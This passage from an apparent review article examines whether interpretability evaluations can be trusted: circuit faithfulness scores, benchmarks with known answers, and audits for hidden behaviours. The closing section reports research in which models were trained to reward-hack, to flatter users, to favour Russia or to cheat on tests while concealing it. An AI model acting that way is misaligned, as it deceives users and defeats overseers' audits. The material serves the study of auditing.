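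The average losses are small. Geng and colleagues ran each prompt with three replacements, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of one percentage point is three answers out of 300. Many of the misranked circuits were therefore almost equally good, and chance could explain some of the reversals. But among the edited circuits for the four language-model tasks, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings led to a loss of at least five points. With zeros as the replacement, 10,607 of 16,234 misrankings did.

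F and Q can also disagree whatever replacement activity is used. If the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.51 and the circuit gives it 0.49, the answer flips, although the KL divergence is only about 0.001. If the model gives 0.95 and the circuit 0.70, the answer stays the same, although the divergence is about 0.20. One circuit can therefore match the model's probabilities more closely than another and still match fewer of its answers.

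Geng and colleagues tested whether the replacement activity partly caused the misrankings. They selected 100 misranked pairs from the discovery experiment, half of them from the language-model tasks. The two circuits in each pair differed by at least half a point in Q, and the score misranked them on both sets of prompts. The researchers kept the circuits unchanged but restored the intact model's activity at some of the overwritten connections. They tried up to 50 selections of connections per pair. A selection counted as a success only if it corrected the ranking on the first set of prompts and again on the second.

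This reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings. In 60 cases, restoring the missing inputs of about 5% of the affected components was enough. The replacement activity therefore contributed to the wrong choice in most of the selected cases, including 49 of the 50 in which it came from real prompts. However, the restored activity may have given a circuit information it could not have computed by itself. The researchers offer the procedure as a diagnosis rather than a better score. The result also does not show how often the same search would overturn a correct ranking.

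The study's standard for a better circuit has a similar weakness. Q is also measured while the rest of the model is overwritten, so the "better" circuit is only the one that does better on another test of a disturbed model. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them. Their study shows that the score can conflict with a reasonable test of behaviour, but it does not show which circuit the model uses.

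Some of this problem is unavoidable, because running a circuit on its own requires replacing the rest of the model with something, but better practice can reduce it. Using zeros as the replacement often led to far more misranked circuits than using activity from other prompts, although not on every task, so testers could at least check whether the preferred circuit changes with the replacement. No one yet knows how to isolate a circuit without disturbing it.

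### Several explanations can fit equally well

Even a test that disturbed nothing might not single out one explanation. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by asking whether the usual criteria for circuits would leave only one explanation of a given behaviour.

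They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A bank could use XOR to flag applicants whose home and branch are in different districts. The model might do this in at least two ways:

- check whether the home or the branch is in Eastfield, check whether both are, and flag the applicant if only the first is true
- check for an Eastfield home with a branch elsewhere, check for the reverse, and flag the applicant if either is true

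Both give the same flags, but if the auditor asks whether part of the model picks out people who live in Eastfield and bank elsewhere, the answer is yes only for the second.

The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to check every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to assign each neuron in a circuit a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched the neuron's activity. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

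They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested these places with interchange interventions and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm, even though the two algorithms describe different computations.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Preferring the simplest interpretation still left more than one.

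These counts probably overstate the problem for an auditor. The circuits did not have to be minimal, so some of the 85 may just be others with irrelevant neurons added. The networks were also tiny compared with a language model. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they could not search the rest of it. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

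All the explanations that fit perfectly give the same outputs on the inputs tested, so they would identify the same applicants as flagged while differing on how the model arrives at the flag. The auditor could rely on what all these explanations have in common, but would have no basis for accepting a claim that only some of them support.

Better practice, such as testing more inputs or requiring an explanation to account for the whole model, could rule out some explanations but might still leave several. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that posit different underlying entities. Physicists can use either because both predict the same experimental results.

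### Matching any algorithm to any model

To test an explanation with interchange interventions, a researcher needs a map between the model's activity and the steps of the proposed algorithm. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which match each step to fixed directions in the activity. Causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, does not require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it.

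The proof relies on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as pieces of text can.
2. Every layer of the network retains enough information to identify the exact input.
3. Every layer has some pattern of activity that leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough for its neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

Because the activity in each layer identifies the input, a sufficiently flexible map can compute the value each step of the algorithm should have for that input. It can also produce activity that makes the network give whatever output the algorithm requires. A perfect score then reflects the power of the map, and a wrong explanation could get one too. Suppose two algorithms give the same decisions as the bank's model, but one starts with missed payments and the other with the applicant's district.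 With a flexible enough map, the bank could get a perfect score for whichever algorithm it preferred.

Sutter and colleagues regard the second and third assumptions as the strongest. They think both hold approximately in practice, though there are known exceptions. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it from limited data.

The researchers therefore tried to train such maps on Pythia, a family of open language models, using a version of Wang and colleagues' name task. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate step, which recorded the order of the two names. With a flexible map, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% on models whose weights were still random. These models could not do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that they can.

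When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the flexible map had low accuracy, a failure to generalise that an ordinary test on new sentences had not revealed. Linear maps were more informative, since they came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model. However, they were sometimes more accurate on the task than the model itself, which suggests that they may have learned some of the task themselves.

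Limiting the map to linear functions avoids the theorem but assumes that the model stores its information linearly. There is good evidence that some models store some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear map could miss these. Probes raise the same problem, because a powerful probe can learn to compute a property instead of finding it in the model, and researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be. Sutter and colleagues likewise found no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

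Some assumption about how the model stores information is therefore unavoidable. Researchers can state it in advance, report results for simpler and more complex maps, and test the maps on inputs that differ substantially from the training data. The auditor would then know what the score depends on, even if nobody could prove the assumption.

### High scores for untrained models

Random models also pose a problem for SAEs. An SAE's features are supposed to reveal what a model has learned, so they should look much worse when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

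They trained SAEs on each ordinary model and on versions with random weights. For each SAE, they had a language model write labels for 100 randomly chosen features. To score a label, they showed the language model passages with certain words marked and asked whether the marks were in the right places for that feature. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. But the test could detect some failures. When the researchers kept the trained weights and gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. The test also distinguished trained from random weights better in small models, and an earlier study had found a clear difference in one-layer models.

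A random network can score well because it still passes on information about its input. If "Eastfield" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, random weights will usually turn it into another consistent list. An SAE can then find a feature for the word, and a language model can easily label it. In the bank's model, a feature labelled "Eastfield" might have an excellent score but reflect only the word's presence in the application. The score wouldn't show that the model had learned anything about the district, or that it used the feature in its decisions.

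Heap and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Random networks may preserve structure already present in language, or they may create some of that structure themselves. Experiments on simplified data supported both, but the researchers did not decide which matters more.

They don't conclude that SAEs fail to find learned features. Another measurement, of whether each feature responded to one particular word or to many different ones, did separate the trained models from the random ones. In the trained models, features covered a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. The features of the random models stayed closer to single words in all layers.

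This obstacle is largely a matter of practice, since researchers could routinely report the score for a random version of the same model, much as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps in 2018. An auditor would then compare the two scores. If a label scores 0.85 on the bank's model and similar labels score 0.83 on a random one, the score is little evidence of anything the model learned. A large difference would be stronger evidence, though it still wouldn't prove that the label was right. Researchers continue to compare SAEs with random baselines, as in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

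### Conflicting studies

Peer review has not always detected these problems. The contradictory studies that Lan and colleagues cite concern small networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining things such as successive shuffles of a deck of cards. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues gave one explanation of how these networks work, and in 2024 Stander and colleagues gave a competing one. Wu and colleagues reconciled the two in 2025.

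Small networks of this kind should be relatively easy to interpret, because researchers know exactly what task the network performs and can inspect every weight. If two credible studies can contradict each other even here, an auditor has reason to be careful with a single study of a much larger model.

But the conflict is weaker evidence of a fundamental limit than it might appear, because both explanations turned out to be partly correct, rather than complete and incompatible explanations that no experiment could separate. Testing both on the same networks, with the same interventions and measures, might have resolved the conflict sooner. For the bank, this would mean having a second team examine the same model, with both teams agreeing in advance on how to compare the results.

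### Error bars

According to Lan and colleagues, Méloux and co-authors proposed in a 2025 paper that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, because interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for spurious patterns. Researchers would report how uncertain an explanation is and test it against specific alternatives.

Suppose one of the bank's circuits matches the model on 97 of 100 applications and another matches it on 95. The 95% confidence intervals, about 92% to 99% and 89% to 98%, overlap so much that the bank shouldn't choose between the circuits on this evidence. The bank could compare the circuits application by application, or test more applications. It could also repeat the search for circuits on different samples of applicants and report how often each connection appeared. A connection that appeared in only half the searches would be weak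 support for an explanation.

This approach would help with near-ties, including many of those in Geng and colleagues' study, and would make comparisons with random models a normal part of testing. But it cannot correct a biased test. If overwriting the rest of the model favours the wrong circuit, a larger sample will only make the bank more confident in its mistake. A confidence interval also cannot determine which sense of completeness the auditor needs.

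### Usefulness

Others would judge an explanation by whether it helps with a stated task. On this view, incompatible explanations can all be acceptable if they let people predict or control the model. Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute in which one group of researchers objected that certain interventions can activate normally dormant pathways and so produce an explanation that misrepresents the model. The researchers they criticised replied that their explanations still let people predict and change the model's behaviour. Stating that the two sides wanted different things from an explanation resolved much of the dispute.

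Usefulness is easiest to judge when the task has a clear result. If a developer uses an explanation to find a fault and the repair works on new cases, the developer may not need to know whether other explanations were possible. Moshkovitz and colleagues favour studies that test explanations on particular tasks, such as debugging or auditing.

There is little evidence of this sort so far. In one survey, 44.1% of respondents said that explanations had helped significantly, and another 32.4% said moderately. Only 11.8% had conducted a user study, so most of these judgements were probably informal. Just 8.8% named compliance with regulations as a goal, so the results are a poor guide to audits.

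Usefulness also cannot replace faithfulness when the task is to check whether a claim is true. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights illustrates that a tool can improve people's work without reflecting how the model reached its output. An explanation that helps the bank's staff process applications faster may be worth having, but it gives the auditor no reason to believe the bank's claim that its model "does not use postcode".

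### Several scores

Reporting several scores avoids having to choose one. Méloux and colleagues mention a proposal, modelled on cognitive neuroscience, to trust an explanation more when it passes many different tests. This is reasonable if the tests can fail independently, but their agreement is much weaker evidence if they share a fault.

Besides KL divergence, Geng and colleagues calculated two other common faithfulness scores, one based on logits and one on probabilities. They made 15,948 comparisons between circuits from the four discovery methods on the language-model tasks, across the different kinds of replacement activity. In 1,354 of these, or about 8.5%, the worse circuit did better on all three scores. In 144 of those cases, it was worse by at least five percentage points. The three scores came from the same altered runs of the model, so anything that disturbed those runs could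 affect them all.

The bank would have stronger evidence if it combined tests that work in different ways. It could test its circuit with several kinds of replacement activity, compare its feature labels with those for a random model, and use the explanation to predict decisions that the unaltered model has yet to make. If the predictions failed, good scores on the other tests would not make up for that. If the explanation passed every test, the auditor could rule out several known ways of being misled, but would still have no estimate of how often explanations with such results are wrong.

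## What do benchmarks with known answers show?

To estimate how often a method's explanations are wrong, researchers need models whose workings they already know. They can make these by compiling a program into a network's weights or by training a network to follow a specified algorithm. Several benchmarks also use ordinary language models, for which the reference answer is only the best account researchers have so far. Methods that do well on one kind of model don't always do well on the other.

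### Building a model with a known mechanism

Miller and colleagues' tiny transformers came from a compiler called Tracr. A programmer writes an algorithm in RASP, a small language whose operations match what transformer layers can do, and Tracr converts the program into transformer weights. *Tracr* (2023) proposes these models as test cases for interpretability tools, because the programmer knows what every part does.

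Compiled networks are very unlike trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of their weights and activations are zero, and that each feature has its own place instead of sharing neurons with others. A method could do well on such a network just by finding the nonzero parts. *Tracr* also says that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

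InterpBench therefore uses trained networks. It contains 86 small transformers, each trained to follow a known algorithm. For 85 of them the algorithm is a Tracr program. For the other, it is a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task (working out that Mary, not John, receives the drink). That model goes from specification to score as follows:

1. Write the algorithm as three steps. The first finds a name that appears twice, the second passes that name on, and the third raises the output for every name except that one.
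2. Take an untrained transformer with six layers and four attention heads per layer, and assign each step to a layer.
3. Train the network on example sentences, with a penalty for wrong answers.
4. During training, swap the activity of an assigned layer with its activity on another sentence. Penalise the network if its output differs from what the algorithm would give after the same swap.
5. Swap activity in the parts that have no assigned step, and penalise any change in the output.
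6. Run a circuit-discovery method on the finished network, and compare its results with the specification.

Gupta and colleagues added the fifth step to an existing training method. Without it, a network that should compute 3x + 2 in one of its three nodes could get every answer right while the other two nodes also affected the output. When they compared networks trained with and without this step, some supposedly irrelevant nodes had large effects in the networks trained without it. They trained their 16 main models until every swap of both kinds gave the right result on the validation data.

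Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained their own version of the name model and used it to mark discovery methods. Each method gives every connection an importance score, and the mark measures how well these scores separate the real circuit from everything else:

AUROC = share of pairs, each with one connection from the circuit and one from outside it, in which the circuit's connection gets the higher score

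Suppose the two connections in a circuit score 0.9 and 0.4, and three connections outside it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a connection in the circuit with one outside it. The circuit's connection scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give about 0.5 on average. On the name model, the best method reached 0.81, while random scores got 0.44.

A method can have an AUROC of 0.81 even when most of the connections it selects are outside the circuit. Suppose a network has 20 connections in the circuit and 980 outside it, and a method selects 80% of the first group and 10% of the second. If it gives every selected connection one score and all the others a lower one, its AUROC is 0.85. It has selected 16 connections in the circuit and 98 outside it, so only 14% of its selections are correct. An auditor would need to know that percentage as well as the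 AUROC.

Benchmarks with known answers can still settle comparisons that other evidence leaves open. Gupta and colleagues tested five discovery methods on their 16 main models. One of them, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose loss affects the output. It clearly beat a version of subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), which learns which nodes to keep. An earlier comparison using circuits that people had worked out by hand was much less conclusive.

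### MIB's two circuit scores

MIB also tests discovery methods on four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The models do the name task, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues fixed the replacement prompt for every example, because changing it can change what the test measures. They also kept a private test set so that developers can't tune their methods to the final questions.

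Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so MIB falls back on the faithfulness ratio, on which a circuit that matches the intact model scores 1. Researchers had used this ratio for two different purposes: to find the parts that help a model perform a task, and to find every part that affects how it does so. MIB gives each purpose its own score. If Cₖ is a method's circuit when it may keep a share k of the model's connections, and f is the circuit's faithfulness, then

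CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

A high CPR is good, and so is a low CMD. In practice, Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and join the points with straight lines. Scoring many sizes avoids having to choose one cut-off, and rewards methods that need fewer connections. An invented example with only three sizes shows how the two scores can disagree:

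| | Nothing kept | Half kept | Everything kept | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Method A scores better on CPR because its middle circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does, perhaps by leaving out parts that push the other way. Method B scores better on CMD because its circuit behaves like the model. The bank's auditor should prefer CMD because even if a circuit refuses people reliably, it explains the model's decisions poorly when it omits the parts that push against refusal.

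A good CMD is weak evidence that a method finds small, readable circuits, because the area calculation gives those circuits little weight. Circuits with at most 1% of the connections are the easiest for a person to read, but they make up only about 1% of the area. The line from half the connections to all of them makes up half of the area. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model would still get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, which is close to what random circuits scored.

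### Scores on known and unknown circuits

The obvious way to measure a connection's importance is to patch it and see what happens, but a large model has too many connections to try them all. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects from gradients, or slopes:

Estimated effect = (change in the activity sent along the connection) × (slope of the task score at the receiving end)

The slope can change along the way, so EAP-IG averages it over several steps, much as integrated gradients does for inputs. On the ordinary models, a version of EAP-IG that takes these steps from the model's inputs had the best average CPR and CMD. Its CMD ranged from about 0.00 on arithmetic to 0.22 on the harder science questions, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for random circuits.

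The results on the known circuit look rather different:

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | Name task in GPT-2 (CMD, lower is better) | Name task in Qwen-2.5 (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, replacing activity with another prompt's | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, replacing activity with an average | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
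| EAP-IG, stepping from the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, stepping at each layer | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Patching every connection had the best CMD on GPT-2 but did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and add that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Information flow routes looks for parts whose outputs resemble the next part's input, without intervening on the model. It matched one version of EAP-IG on the known circuit but did far worse on both language models.

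Part of the discrepancy arises because CMD swaps in activity from another prompt, which favours methods that do the same during their search. The table also compares different models, so it can't show that CMD picks the wrong circuit in GPT-2. But it gives an auditor no reason to assume that the method with the best faithfulness score is most likely to find the real mechanism.

A competition at the BlackboxNLP workshop produced newer results in November 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. Averaging the scores of four existing methods gave the highest CPR on the name task in GPT-2, at 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits favoured the right name much more strongly than the model itself did. Another team discarded connections that helped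 on some samples of the data and hurt on others, and did especially well on CMD.

Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, since the best method depended on both the score used and the model. One entry, which traced whole paths from input to output, had a CMD on the name task of 0.02 in GPT-2 and 0.57 in Qwen-2.5. Many entries covered only some of the models, so a method's leaderboard rank may be a poor guide to how well it works on models its developers didn't try. The leaderboard stayed open to new entries after the competition.

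### Finding where a model stores a concept

An auditor may care less about a whole circuit than about one quantity, such as the applicant's district. MIB's second track tests whether a method can find where a model stores such a quantity. The method selects a set of features, and the benchmark swaps their activity between two inputs.

For example, MIB proposes that a model adding 17 and 25 works out that 7 + 5 requires carrying a one. Adding 30 and 47 requires no carry. If a method has found the "carry" features, replacing their activity on 17 + 25 with their activity on 30 + 47 should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is interchange-intervention accuracy, given as a percentage.

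MIB includes part of RAVEL, an earlier test of this kind that Huang and colleagues built in 2024 using facts about cities. Replacing the features for "country" in a prompt about Paris with those for Tokyo should make the model answer "Japan" when asked which country Paris is in, without changing its answers about Paris's continent and language. Half the swaps should change the answer and half shouldn't, so a method can't do well by changing everything at once. The bank would have the same difficulty separating district from income.

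These are the RAVEL results for Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, averaged over its layers:

| Features swapped | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the purpose | 75% | 57% | 62% |
| Selected neurons | 66% | 53% | 54% |
| Selected SAE features | 64% | 49% | 53% |
| All the activity at that point | 48% | 49% | 45% |

The first method, distributed alignment search, had an advantage because it learned its features from the same swaps it had to get right. The SAE learned its features without that help, and researchers then trained a filter to select the relevant ones. But SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons selected with the same kind of filter. Mueller and colleagues found this pattern across most of the benchmark. They tested published collections of SAEs for two model families, so a different SAE might do better. Still, the result undermines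 the assumption that SAE features are always a more natural unit than neurons.

Two other benchmarks from 2025 give similar reasons for caution. In Wu and colleagues' AxBench, SAEs did poorly at steering (pushing a model's output towards a chosen concept) against simple baselines such as asking for the concept in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues' SAEBench, which compares SAEs only with one another, found that better proxy scores did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. A vendor's report that a new SAE recovers more of the model's loss is therefore not enough to show that it would help an auditor.

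Failures on MIB's second track are hard to interpret because the "known" quantity is only a hypothesis about an ordinary model. On the addition task, no method found convincing evidence of a carry. Gemma-2's results were no better than chance, and the best method for Llama-3.1 averaged 54%. Every method may have missed the carry, or these models may add numbers some other way. The benchmark also excludes examples the model gets wrong, although an auditor would be particularly interested in applicants whom the bank's model wrongly refused.

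A higher benchmark score can also be misleading. In the 2025 competition, one team added nonlinear steps to distributed alignment search, and the method's average score for finding the country of a city in Llama-3.1 rose from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues caution that nonlinear methods can find features that aren't in the model, as Sutter and colleagues had shown with random networks, and they call for further checks. The new method may be better at finding the model's own features, or it may be better at creating features that pass the test.

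### Six kinds of evidence in place of one score

CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits, reports several results side by side. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe its six tests:

| Evidence | Question |
|---|---|
| Causal patching | Does the behaviour survive when activity outside the circuit shifts towards another prompt's? |
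| Ablation | Does the circuit work after the tester removes everything else? |
| Stability | Does a fresh sample of examples lead to a similar circuit? |
| Robustness | Does the score hold up when the tester rewords or otherwise alters the prompts? |
| Baseline comparison | Does the circuit beat random selections of the same size, and selections of the largest weights? |
| Generalisation | Does the circuit work on a related task? |

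Seth and colleagues first ran the library on the name task in GPT-2 and compared each method's top 15 components with 15 of the attention heads in Wang and colleagues' published circuit. The first two scores below use the faithfulness scale, and the third is the share of the published heads that the method found.

| Method | Patching | Ablation | Published heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
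| EAP-GP, a variant with a different integration path | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% |
| CD-T, which tracks relevant information through the model | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% |

CD-T's circuit included none of the published heads, but a zero on this measure doesn't establish that CD-T was wrong. The circuit passed both faithfulness tests, so CD-T might have found a different set of components that is enough for the task. The comparison is also partly unfair, because 12 of CD-T's top 15 components were MLP layers. GPT-2 needs its MLP layers as well as attention heads for this task, but the published circuit contains only attention heads.

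The tests also gave different results on other models. Seth and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits for two tasks in six model families. Patching scores were all at least 0.91, while ablation scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. A vendor could report only the patching scores without saying anything false.

A stability score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Seth and colleagues measure stability as the number of components that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The average for the name task in Llama-3.2-1B was 0.83. But a circuit for this task kept 371 of the model's 528 components, and two random selections of that size would score about 0.54. The circuits were therefore more alike than chance would predict, but by less than 0.83 might suggest.

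Researchers can also use the library to test whether a faithfulness score predicts anything useful. Seth and colleagues used ten methods to choose the least important 30% of a Llama model's structure, removed the parts each method chose, and measured the model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Methods with higher patching scores tended to preserve less accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.78). Removing the parts that EAP-IG ranked lowest preserved 57% of the original accuracy, barely more than the 52% preserved by random removal, while another circuit method preserved 99%.

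A separate experiment used circuit scores to decide which parts of a model to protect when storing most of its numbers less precisely. Ablation scores predicted how much accuracy the model kept (correlation 0.73), but patching scores did not. Fine-tuning only the parts that a circuit method ranked highest was no better on average than fine-tuning a random selection of the same size.

The library's own developers produced these results. They ran most experiments only once, and they describe the striking pruning correlation as one case, not a general estimate. Compressing a model is also a different task from auditing one. Even so, the results are a good reason to test a score against the task it will be used for. Reporting six results makes a weak one harder to hide, but CircuitKIT doesn't specify how high each should be or what to conclude when they conflict.

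### What carries over to real models

Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence that their InterpBench networks behave like naturally trained ones. In one example, the distribution of weights is much closer to an ordinary network's than Tracr's is. They also trained ordinary networks on 11 tasks. For all three kinds of network, they removed the nodes that ACDC had rejected and measured the remaining accuracy. The results for InterpBench's networks tracked those for the ordinary networks more closely than Tracr's did. This supports applying results from InterpBench to other small networks that do the same simple tasks, but those networks are very different from a model that reads loan applications.

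The training procedure also removes some of the properties that make real models hard to explain. GPT-2 has backup heads that take over when others fail, while InterpBench's training penalises any part that compensates for a swap. Rai and colleagues found that a language model may need different circuits for different versions of one task, but each InterpBench model has a single specified algorithm. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models have too few features to show the neuron sharing common in larger models. A method could therefore do well on all 86 models and still miss a second route by which the bank's model uses location.

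They defend the benchmark by arguing that a method that fails where the answer is known shouldn't be trusted much elsewhere. This is a good reason to reject a tool that can't find postcode in a small network built to rely on it, provided the failure comes from the method and not from something odd about the network. Gupta and colleagues raised the second possibility when they objected to testing on Tracr models. The cause of a failure can be hard to identify. For example, ACDC did well on InterpBench but badly in CircuitKIT's test on GPT-2, and Seth and colleagues blame the second result on forcing its circuits to a fixed size.

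Circuits that people have worked out in real models aren't artificial, but they may be wrong or incomplete. Geng and colleagues, who found that faithfulness scores can misrank circuits even on InterpBench, used published circuits as starting points without assuming they were the best available. When they ran Wang and colleagues' circuit on new prompts, it gave the same answer as GPT-2 99% of the time. That is strong evidence that the circuit reproduces the behaviour, but Wang and colleagues' own worst-case search had shown that it was incomplete. Judging other methods against this circuit could therefore penalise a method for finding a part that Wang and colleagues missed.

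## Can interpretability tools find behaviour that was planted on purpose?

To test interpretability tools on a full-sized language model, researchers can train one hidden behaviour into it, ask people or AI agents to find the behaviour, and see whether the tools help. Researchers specify the whole mechanism of the small networks in InterpBench, but nobody can do that for a large model.

For the loan model, such an exercise could go as follows:

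1. Train a copy of the model to refuse borderline applicants from Eastfield, and check that it does.
2. Train the copy not to admit this when someone asks.
3. Give the copy to auditors who don't know what is wrong with it. Some can only send it applications and questions (black-box access), while others can also examine its internal activity (white-box access).
4. Have the auditors name the behaviour, and mark their answers.

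Benefit of a tool = (success rate with the tool) − (success rate without it)

This measures how useful a tool is in an audit, not whether its explanations are faithful. Suppose an SAE feature is labelled "rural addresses" but really responds to long street names. The wrong label might still prompt an auditor to compare applicants by address and discover the Eastfield refusals. Another auditor might overlook a correctly labelled "Eastfield" feature among hundreds. The success rate also depends on the auditor's skill, the time available and how well the behaviour is hidden.

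### From human teams to AI agents

Later work builds on a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training in ways its designers didn't intend, and then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the exercise. Auditors have had more difficulty in exercises with models that hide their abilities, and in one of these black-box access was not enough.

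AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat an audit as often as they like. It contains 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some versions flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the AI company where several of the benchmark's creators work. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained two models on example conversations and two on invented documents describing it. They also trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using a milder method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

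The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model and then made ten guesses. Another language model counted the audit as a success if any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. The agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, which makes more than 11,000 audits. These are some of the results:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
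|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three methods without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful methods are all black-box. In text completion, the model continues plain text outside its usual chat format. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and the model finishes it. The helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the answers. The same methods gave no benefit without the helper model, so the number and variety of the prompts probably mattered as much as the methods.

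The five white-box tools were SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering and the logit lens, which shows the words a model favours partway through its calculation. Their average benefit depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model:

| Training | Average effect of the white-box tools |
|---|---|
| Documents, milder training against confession | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
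| Conversations, milder training | Within about one percentage point of chat alone |
| Documents, stronger training | 3.5 points worse than chat alone |
| Conversations, stronger training | 3.8 points worse |

SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types, although they helped in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 audits with chat alone, and in eight with an SAE, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the black-box methods. The researchers had used this model as one of 12 to tune their tools, so the SAE's result may be somewhat inflated.

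### Why good evidence may not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without having an agent investigate. They collected each tool's output on fixed prompts and had a language model judge whether the output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not improve the agent's success rate, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

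The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it without a helper. Other tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these instead of on more productive questions.

The agent could also see good evidence and fail to draw the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers needed to pass the tests. The SAE found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A vendor's demonstration that its tool displays an "Eastfield" feature therefore doesn't show that an auditor would work out how the bank's model treats people from Eastfield. A more capable agent, or an experienced person, might make better use of the same evidence.

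The scoring ignores false alarms. An agent that made nine wrong guesses and one right one would get full marks, but a bank would reasonably object to an audit report with nine false findings. Measuring false alarms would require running the same agent on models with nothing planted in them. Even then, an unexpected finding could be real, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks Llama already had.

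### Models that keep a secret

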